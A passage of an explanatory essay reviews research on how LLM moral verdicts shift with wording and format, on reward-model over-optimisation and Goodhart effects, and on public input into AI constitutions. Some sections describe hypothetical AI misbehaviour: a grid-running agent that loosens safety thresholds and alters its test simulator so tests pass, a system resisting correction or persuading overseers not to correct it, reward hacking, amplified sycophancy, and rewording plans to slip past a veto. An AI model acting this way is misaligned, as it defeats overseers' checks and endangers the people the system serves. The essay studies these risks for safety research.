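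Persuasive cues could count as evidence, since friends who know both parties may have good reason to take a side. Such cues did not always help the narrator, though. Self-justification, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across the dataset. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often gives her severe anxiety. Most of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when that sentence replaced his closing question. People also distrust those who protest their innocence, so it is hard to call this response an error, but the effect is large for one sentence that adds no facts about the tea.

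### The format of the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas and changed only how they asked for the verdict. The main experiment had asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. They tried three other formats: asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions to the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and giving the model the story with no instructions. The verdict was the same across these three formats in only 35.7% of cases.

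That figure exaggerates how unstable the models are. When a model got no instructions, it wrote ordinary advice, and another AI model inferred a verdict from it. Two people who sorted 100 of these replies into the five verdicts agreed on only 66.1% of them, so some apparent flips are disagreements about what the model meant. When the formats asked for a verdict, the verdicts matched in 67.6% of cases. The sample also underrepresented verdicts that blamed the other party, which were by far the most stable. It contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, but more than half of the verdicts in the full dataset blamed the other party.

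Even so, models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when the format required a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they had no instructions, because they then tended to offer sympathy and practical suggestions instead. Chatbot users normally get this second kind of answer, so a benchmark that forces a choice may measure judgments they seldom see.

Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts on the 1,200 cases, even after long deliberation. Verdicts varied most on cases where the models rechecked their conclusions while reasoning, probably because those cases were hard. Flips were concentrated in cases where a model's verdicts already varied between runs. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped at least three times as often as those that blamed the other party.

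### "Should" and "should not"

A stricter test of consistency is to ask a model whether someone should do something and, separately, whether they should not. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 14 dilemmas to 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to say whether they agreed that he should rob the store and, in a separate prompt, whether they agreed that he should not.

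The researchers scored a model as favouring the robbery if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not". If wording made no difference, models would favour an action equally often under both versions. Across all 14 dilemmas, the American commercial models favoured the proposed action 25% of the time with "should" and 34% with "should not". For a group of mostly Chinese commercial models, the rate fell from 37% to 21%. For four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, it rose from 24% to 77%, because they disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements under either wording.

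Some of the changes behind these averages were very large. In the robbery case, the American models' figure rose from 40% to 98%. Taken literally, their answers mean that they almost always rejected the statement that the repairman should not rob the store.

The models probably didn't mean it. They had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons, and two trained annotators who read 198 of the responses found that the reasons often contradicted the choice. Of the 102 responses scored as favouring the action, 39 did not really favour it, and 25 of those argued against it. A model that writes "disagree" and then explains why robbery is wrong has misused the answer format. Using the annotators' readings and adjusting for how the responses were sampled, Elkins and Chun estimate that models supported the action 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not". The difference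 remains but is much smaller than the raw scores for the least stable models suggest.

Sensitivity to wording also varied widely between models. The largest difference between any two of four phrasings was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though two of the phrasings changed more than the word "not". For Grok 4.1, the difference was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. Reasoning may have helped here because keeping track of a negation takes logic rather than moral judgment. Removing the randomness from models' word choices didn't reduce the differences, so simple sampling noise doesn't explain them.

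### Inaction, "no" and the status quo

Some reversals in models' judgments follow a pattern. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

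A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", while people were not. If an employee who has discovered fraud asks a model with this bias whether to report it, the model might say "no", but it might also say "no" if she asks whether to keep quiet. The advice she gets would then depend on how she words the question. Both results held in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit and another 491 people.

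The team traced the biases to post-training. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had them, but neither the base model nor Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did. The base model's result is weak evidence, because base models can answer surveys almost at random, and random answers show no bias. Centaur's is better evidence, because its training taught it to respond as people do in experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases were induced by training the model on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. Perhaps raters reward caution in single answers without seeing how the model would have answered the opposite question.

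Chatbots also appear to favor a policy more when it is described as already in force. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo wrote policy dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicted with another goal, such as protecting wildlife. They described each policy either as new or as already in force. Six chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy existed and about 34% when it was new, and two newer models from 2026 did the same. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend continuing an existing policy than adopting a new one, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the rate only roughly doubled.

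This bias may be reasonable. A policy already in force has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has downsides of its own, so it matters whether the policy already exists. The researchers don't recommend removing the bias altogether, since caution about change is often sensible. But the size of the effect is hard to justify in one of their examples, a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate and lose 1% of the emissions savings. A chatbot advised against introducing the rule and also against repealing it.

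A chatbot biased toward answering "no" would have given the same two answers, so this example can't distinguish a preference for existing policy from the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The same problem applies to the two models that rejected 83–94% of the Swiss referendum proposals in Barmettler's study, since voting "no" usually keeps the law as it is. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to include questions such as "Should we keep this policy?", to which a defender of the status quo would answer "yes".

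### When the facts do change

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model has good judgment, since a model that never changed its verdict would have a flip rate of zero. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) therefore changed moral dilemmas in ways that psychologists know to influence people. They took ambiguous cases from MoralChoice in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, and used GPT-4o to write up to three new versions of each. One spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with a relative. For example, someone who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child.

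The study put the cases to 22 models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 times each, and averaged the results over three question formats and both orders of the options. Averaging cancels much of the formatting noise that affects other studies. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

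A survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases found shifts similar in size to the models', but with different causes. People's judgments moved most when the person affected was a relative (12.2 points) and least when the question spelled out the consequences (8.3 points), while most models responded most strongly to the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts had a correlation of 0.40 with people's when the consequences changed, but only 0.09 when the relationship did. With just 20 cases, these correlations are too imprecise to establish that any particular model ignores family ties. They do show that a score for agreement on the original cases can miss differences in how models and people react to the new versions. For example, a model might share people's verdict on smuggling for a stranger without having learned how much it matters to them whose child is ill.

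### Surveys that change with their format

The doubts began with questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to ten models. Without an instruction to choose, three of the four GPT models never picked one of the four permitted answers. In 95 of 100 invalid responses sampled from all ten models, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion. Most earlier studies had avoided such responses by insisting on an answer, which in effect made models take sides when they would otherwise have declined.

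The researchers also asked the questions in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The resulting positions on the test's political map were further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

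Khan and colleagues found the same weakness in five larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 questions from international surveys and reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who compared a model's answers with national averages could therefore match it to a different country just by reversing the scale. The models ran without sampling randomness, so chance can't account for the shifts.

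These results, together with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that base models mostly follow the labels on the options, are a strong reason to distrust any study that used only one format, but a weaker reason to think that models have no values. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the map however Röttger and colleagues phrased the questions, although the wording changed how far left they appeared.

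### Evidence of something stable

Other studies have also found stable answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way politically across different questionnaires. In 2024 Jared Moore and colleagues asked GPT-4o and large open models several thousand value-laden questions, and found the answers fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations and related questions. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. That fits the Reddit results, where flips were concentrated in cases the model was already unsure about.

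In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking more closely. Khan and colleagues objected that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared once it was allowed to say it had no preference. This doesn't fully explain the consistency, because a model that picked at random whenever it was indifferent would not produce an orderly ranking. Something systematic must guide the forced choices, whether it is a preference or only a habit of breaking ties the same way.

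Researchers can partly avoid the problem of wording by looking inside a model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on three small base models (OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B). Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one of six moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. This gave a direction for each foundation, as in Yu and colleagues' study.

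The cosine of the angle between two of these directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would all be near 1 if the model had only a general signal for morality, and near 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated topics. They averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The model therefore seems to distinguish care from loyalty while also representing something they share. This pattern appeared early in pretraining, so it doesn't depend on the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse requests.

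Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller against protocol. The direction for a dilemma lay partly in the plane defined by its two foundations, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a representation of the tension between the foundations rather than of a verdict already reached. If larger models work the same way, a model might represent both sides of a case the same way across wordings and reach a verdict only when it has to answer, when the wording could affect the result. That would explain why rewording changes judgments on balanced cases but not on lopsided ones.

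This evidence is limited. Each foundation's probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the shared component might partly reflect emotional intensity rather than morality. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Yu and colleagues went further by adding a foundation's direction to models' activations, which changed the models' questionnaire answers. Sauter and Schirmer used a similar method to raise or lower models' sensitivity to context. But a model can have a stable representation of loyalty without making stable judgments about when other considerations should outweigh it, and a system with human values as its goal would need both.

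### Are people any steadier?

People's judgments change with framing too. They tend to think causing harm is worse than allowing it, which *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* calls the action–omission effect. *A moral Turing test* reports that people are less willing to sacrifice one person for several when they would have to push the victim themselves. Two early GPT-3.5 models reproduced that reluctance. People also favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put cyclists and pedestrians ahead of drivers. Those who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver.

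A model that has learned from people should therefore show some framing effects, and one that showed none would predict people badly. This makes stability harder to use as a sign of quality. A model used to forecast public reactions to a planned cycle lane must account for the fact that the word "planned" will reduce support, but someone who wants it to judge whether the lane is a good idea would prefer it to ignore the word, or at least to give it no more weight than it deserves.

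Cheung and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because people and models answered the same questions. Models were more biased towards inaction than people were. They were also biased towards answering "no", which can't be an accurate reflection of human psychology because people didn't show that bias. We have no such comparison for the other large effects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not show their rewritten stories to people, so we don't know whether 24.3% is high compared with how people would respond. People might also have changed their minds about who was to blame in the story of the caffeinated tea if they had read it in the third person.

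### Noisy answers or no stable concept?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* left open whether models have an underlying view that wording obscures or have no underlying view. If they have one, averaging their verdicts over many wordings should reveal it. Researchers could test this by writing 20 versions of each of several hundred cases, splitting each case's versions at random into two sets of ten, and checking whether a model's average verdicts on one set predict its averages on the other.

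A standard formula from psychological testing gives the result to expect. If verdicts under any two wordings have a correlation of *r* across cases, averages over *k* wordings should have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.5 and ten wordings, this is 0.91, so even a model whose answers often conflict would have a clear underlying view. With *r* = 0.05 it is only 0.34, and ten wordings would be too few to reveal a view if there were one.

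Averaging across wordings doesn't remove a bias they all share, so the wordings have to be balanced. If every version asked "Should she report it?", a model's tendency to say "no" would look like a firm opinion that she shouldn't. Half of the versions should therefore ask whether she should keep quiet. Researchers should also compare results between styles of wording, because an average would be misleading if forum-style posts and third-person accounts activated different value concepts.

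Probes could show whether rewording changes the model's judgment or only its answer. Researchers would first train a probe to read the model's leaning from its activations, using cases on which its verdict never changes. They would then apply the probe to pairs of wordings that produce opposite verdicts. If the probe gave the same reading for both, the model's judgment would have stayed the same and only its answer would have changed. Elkins and Chun's annotators found something like this in the responses that chose "disagree" and then argued for the opposite. If the reading reversed along with the verdict, the wording would have changed the judgment, or at least the part of it that a probe can detect.

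Such tests need current models, because the newest model named in these experiments is GPT-5.4 and most of the large effects come from models released in 2025 or earlier. People also need to answer the same 20 versions. If a model's averages matched people's and were equally reliable, developers could use its judgment by asking each question in many ways, though this would take more computing. If the averages were unreliable even with hundreds of wordings, developers could still train the model to answer consistently, but the training would create a view rather than uncover one the model had learned from people.

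## What happens when a system optimises for a slightly wrong concept of values?

A language model that gives moral advice mostly judges the ordinary situations its users bring to it. A system that optimises for the same concept of values instead searches for the options that score highest, and some options score highly only because the concept is wrong about them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises hard for it.

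*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third only 2% of the time. The answers' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The learned score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, and the third answer has so much of that feature that it scores highest. An adviser who used the score to choose between the two common answers would choose correctly. Without further training, the model's answers have an average acceptability of 0.74. Training the model hard enough to maximise the score would lower that average to 0.4, because the model would always give the third answer.

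### A worked model

In the simplest model of this problem, an option's score is its true value plus an error that has nothing to do with the true value. Let both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, and let the true value have a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

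expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

Here an option's expected true value is its score divided by 1.25, or 0.8 of the score. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 100 random options, the winner's score averages 2.8 and its true value averages 2.2. With a million options, the averages are 5.4 and 4.4. Choosing from more options therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but still leads to better choices. A perfect judge would have found options worth 2.5 and 4.9 on average, so the scoring error loses about a tenth of the possible gain.

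The gain from selection can vanish if the error is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in Theorem 5 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as a system accepts only higher and higher scores, the expected true value of what it accepts falls back to the average of all options. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense, and that the tail of the true value is sufficiently thinner.

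The table compares the two cases. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance of 0.25.

| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

If errors are heavy-tailed, about one option in 36,000 reaches a score of 10, nearly always because of a huge error. A score that high would practically never occur if errors were normally distributed.

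In both columns, the score's correlation with true value is 0.89, the same as GPT-4o's correlation with World Values Survey averages in Mohammadi and colleagues' test. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark that reports only a correlation to determine whether a concept is safe to optimise.

Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad options but has large, normally distributed errors for middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling options, and the gain again disappears. Some errors do no harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly.

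### When the errors fall on one group

The average can rise while some people become worse off. For example, a planning system might learn what makes a good town from drivers' comments, in a town where nine in ten residents drive and the rest can't. Each point it adds to its score might make every driver one point better off and every non-driver one point worse off. The average resident would then gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. This matches the 0.8 in the harmless case above, so a developer who watched only the average would think that harder optimisation was working, even though each non-driver would lose ten points for every eight the average resident gained.

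Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) produced a milder version of this with film reviews in *MaxMin-RLHF*. The majority in their data wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have suited everyone, but a language model trained on a single reward model for both groups wrote very positive text without regard to length. The researchers also prove that a group's loss has a lower limit, which rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They propose learning a separate reward model for each group and maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off. That would protect the non-drivers, provided the data revealed them as a group.

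When people's values differ, a system trained on their preferences may not satisfy them well even on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction that a training method achieves with the best it could have achieved. In the worst cases, RLHF achieves only a tiny fraction of the best, partly because comparisons pooled from many people don't show how much each of them cares. Typical losses may be far smaller. Existing reward models do seem to be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

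### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a language model is optimised for a learned approximation of it. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they then used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 models for a proxy's score and scored the results with the large reward model.

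They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from where it started, the true reward *R* followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β, fitted to the data, set how fast the true reward first rises and how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. The researchers devised the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks. A larger language model did not over-optimise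 more than a smaller one.

In the worked model, true value never falls as the score rises, so normal errors alone can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to proxies that fail outside the range of their training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Heavy tails are a less likely cause, because the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues tested them. They suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

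*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model. But true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which it could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

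In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) also considered the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the stand-in for people and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They theorise that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. On the simplest reading, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The square-root formula fitted the results well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, though returns from extra data diminish steeply under either formula.

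All these experiments compare one model with another model or its judgments. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses part of that gap. According to its analysis, optimisation amplifies a bias towards agreeing with users that raters' preferences have already put into the reward. A slight preference for flattery among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

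### The Deep Value Benchmark

A system can also learn the wrong concept when its examples fit two concepts equally well. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who explain the options thoroughly, and those doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant might learn that the patient values being informed, or that the patient likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn the underlying value or the surface preference in cases like this.

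Each prompt showed a model a series of choices by one user in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language. The final question separated the value from the feature by offering an informal agent that avoided harm and a formal one that promoted justice. The benchmark's score is the share of these questions on which the model predicts the user will follow the value. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5.

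The nine models, from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families, averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. The smaller model did better in three of five comparisons within a family, although the differences averaged only 0.07. The number of examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

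The models matched values accurately when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so these scores don't show that the models lacked the values. The superficial answer isn't clearly a mistake either, because the examples supported both answers equally and some users do care about formality. None of the study's three human validation experiments asked people to make the same prediction, so we don't know whether people would score much higher. The "training" consisted of examples in a prompt. It didn't change the models' weights, and no system optimised for anything. The benchmark does show that these models tended to choose the superficial feature when the examples left the choice open, which is a problem for any developer who hopes to get a system to pursue a value by giving it examples.

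### When familiar associations split

A concept can fit every case people have encountered and still be unclear in a new one. In ordinary life, people who are flourishing tend to be healthy, cheerful, free to make their own choices and close to their friends, so people rarely have to ask which of these "human flourishing" refers to. A system with new powers might be able to make people permanently cheerful by drugging them, or keep them healthy by taking away their choices. Alignment researchers call this "the tails coming apart", because traits that usually go together separate at the extremes.

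Some differences between the concept a system optimises for and the correct one can be harmless. If cheerfulness and freedom had a correlation of 0.9 under all conditions, the most cheerful of a million possible lives would also be extremely free, though probably not the freest. The danger is that the correlation may depend on conditions that a powerful system can change. Cheerfulness and freedom go together partly because free people can leave what makes them miserable, and a drug that made people cheerful whether or not they were free would break that link.

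In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes concedes that the concept could split in this way under his own plan, and his answer is to "just hope for the best". Better data about present-day values wouldn't solve this, because people haven't yet decided what they think about many of the new cases either.

### Optimising mildly

One remedy is to limit how selective the system is. Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that a system could choose at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of options instead of taking the top one. This works well for the heavy-tailed errors in the table. Options that score at least 3 are the top 0.4% and have an average true value of 2.1, and being much more selective lowers that average. If the errors are normally distributed, limiting selection in this way gives up some value but does no harm.

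It is hard to know when to stop optimising. At a minimum score of 2, the two columns of the table are almost the same, so a developer who had optimised only mildly couldn't tell which kind of error the system had. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under a weak condition, optimising even an objective that carries very little information about what people want can do better than not optimising, if the designer limits the system's capabilities by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' law, but their proof doesn't show how to find the right amount. For reward models, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

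Developers already restrain optimisation by penalising a model for drifting from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. For example, if one answer earned a million points, a model that gave it once in 10,000 replies would raise its average score by 100. The penalty would barely increase, because the model would behave normally otherwise.

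### Keeping the concept open to correction

Developers could also correct the concept as they find its mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the proxy with a newly trained one *k* times during optimisation would raise the final reward by an amount proportional to log *k*. Going from 10 rounds to 100 would add only as much as going from one to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

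Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors even if nobody has noticed them. In the worked model, averaging four scores with independent errors would cut the error variance to about 0.06 and raise the 0.8 to 0.94. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some failures occur in every model in the group, and averaging does not reduce those.

When errors are heavy-tailed, removing the largest one leaves the next largest at the top of the ranking. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that designers can fix any flaw they have found, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid with the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code, so the tests still pass. The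 operators might learn of the error only from a serious blackout. The researchers think continually updating the objective is promising, but they haven't proved it prevents catastrophe.

A system might also resist correction, because a corrected concept would give its current plans a lower score. An accurate concept of human values could help prevent this, since it would include people's wish to be able to stop and correct powerful machines. In the worked model, this is like deducting five points from any option that disables human oversight. The deduction would stop the system from disabling oversight for a gain of three points, but an error of 10 points elsewhere in the concept would outweigh it. An absolute rule against disabling oversight could not be outweighed in this way, but its effect would depend on how well the system understood oversight. The system might count itself as open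 to correction while persuading its overseers never to correct it.

### Relying on agreement about catastrophes

Developers could also use the learned concept to veto catastrophic plans, which nearly everyone would reject. Suppose that 1% of a million plans would be catastrophic and the veto catches 99.9% of those, so that ten get through. If the veto's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the system's score, the chance that the system picks one of the ten is about 1 in 99,000, down from 1 in 100 without the veto.

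But if the score and the veto come from the same model, a bad plan that scores well may well pass the veto too, and the highest-scoring plan could be one of the ten. Sensitivity to wording would make this worse. If the veto had an independent 99% chance of rejecting each wording of a bad plan, a system that tried 100 wordings would have a 63% chance of getting the plan through.

The worked model understates the possible harm because the worst outcome it predicts is an average option. An average chatbot answer is fine, but an average arrangement of the world's matter would kill everyone. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accounts for this difference by comparing a system's results with two baselines. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and the second is the value of a world whose history had nothing to do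 with human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase does slightly worse than the first baseline. A catastrophe is a fall most of the way from the first baseline to the second, which would undo most of what human effort has achieved.

An earlier paper by the same researchers proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The main proof assumes that one outcome's value gives no information about any other's. An extension lets outcomes within a cluster share a value, but one cluster's value still gives no information about another's. Learned value concepts are useful because they generalise much more widely than that, so the theorem doesn't refute Wentworth's hope that a good enough representation would avoid the problem. But it does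 show how much that hope depends on the concepts generalising well.

### How much accuracy is enough?

How accurate a value concept needs to be depends on how hard the system searches and what kinds of errors the concept makes. An experiment could measure this with real people instead of a large reward model. Researchers would train several value concepts to different correlations with ordinary human judgments, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They would also train some with the same correlation but from different base models or raters, so that their errors differed. A planning system would then use each concept to choose the best of 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million plans for a simulated town, including some plans that made residents cheerful but less free.

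To keep the cost down, people who had played no part in training would judge only the winning plans. They would need time to study the consequences, and a second group could be paid to look for hidden harms. The researchers would report the results for each group of residents and compare them with the results of leaving the town as it was.

If every concept above a certain correlation kept producing better plans as the search widened, that correlation would be accurate enough for a search of that size. If concepts with the same correlation produced their best plans at very different search sizes, accuracy on ordinary cases would not be a usable safety standard. Developers would then have to measure errors among the plans a system rates most highly, and repeat the measurement whenever the system could search more widely.

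## Can the public supply the values?

A developer who doesn't trust what a model has inferred about people's values could ask people how they want AI systems to behave. Anthropic, OpenAI and several academic teams have tried this since 2023. Most asked between 500 and 1,500 people and turned the answers into written principles or training data.

### The case for asking

A handful of companies decide how the most widely used chatbots behave. Those decisions affect everyone else, but learning values from text doesn't give other people a say in them. The people who wrote the text never agreed to this use of it, and they can't object when a model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Gabriel argues for fair procedures on the grounds that people who had a fair chance to influence the choice of principles may accept ones they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

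The people a system affects also know things its designers don't. A blind person knows how tiresome it is to listen to a screen reader work through a wide table. Pretraining text probably contains little about how a chatbot should treat such a user, because people wrote most of it before chatbots were common. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that written principles have a further advantage over ratings, because people can read, cite and argue about them, whereas ratings leave the values behind them unstated.

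Fairness and knowledge are separate reasons to ask the public about values, and they need different evidence. Asking is worthwhile for fairness even if the public produces the same principles the company would have written. But to get a more accurate concept of what people value, developers and their models have to learn something new from the answers.

### From votes to principles

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, to train a language model on principles written by Americans (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also turned away people who had never read about or discussed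 generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. They voted agree, disagree or pass on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

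Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because no change to the model's constitution could give it that ability. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but the same rule would exclude fewer statements today, because a system that can send email could report a crime.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers looked for agreement across groups with different opinions. Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is

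P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2),

where each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. With more groups, there would be more terms to multiply.

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If 98% of the large group and 60% of the small one support a statement, its overall support is 90%, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. A statement with 90% support in the large group and 85% in the small one has slightly lower overall support, 89%, but scores 0.77. The rule therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one that mostly disagrees with it.

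But it protects only minorities who vote alike on many statements. If 14% of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the score would be 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the statement would have been included. The score would be the same even if all the objectors had the same disability.

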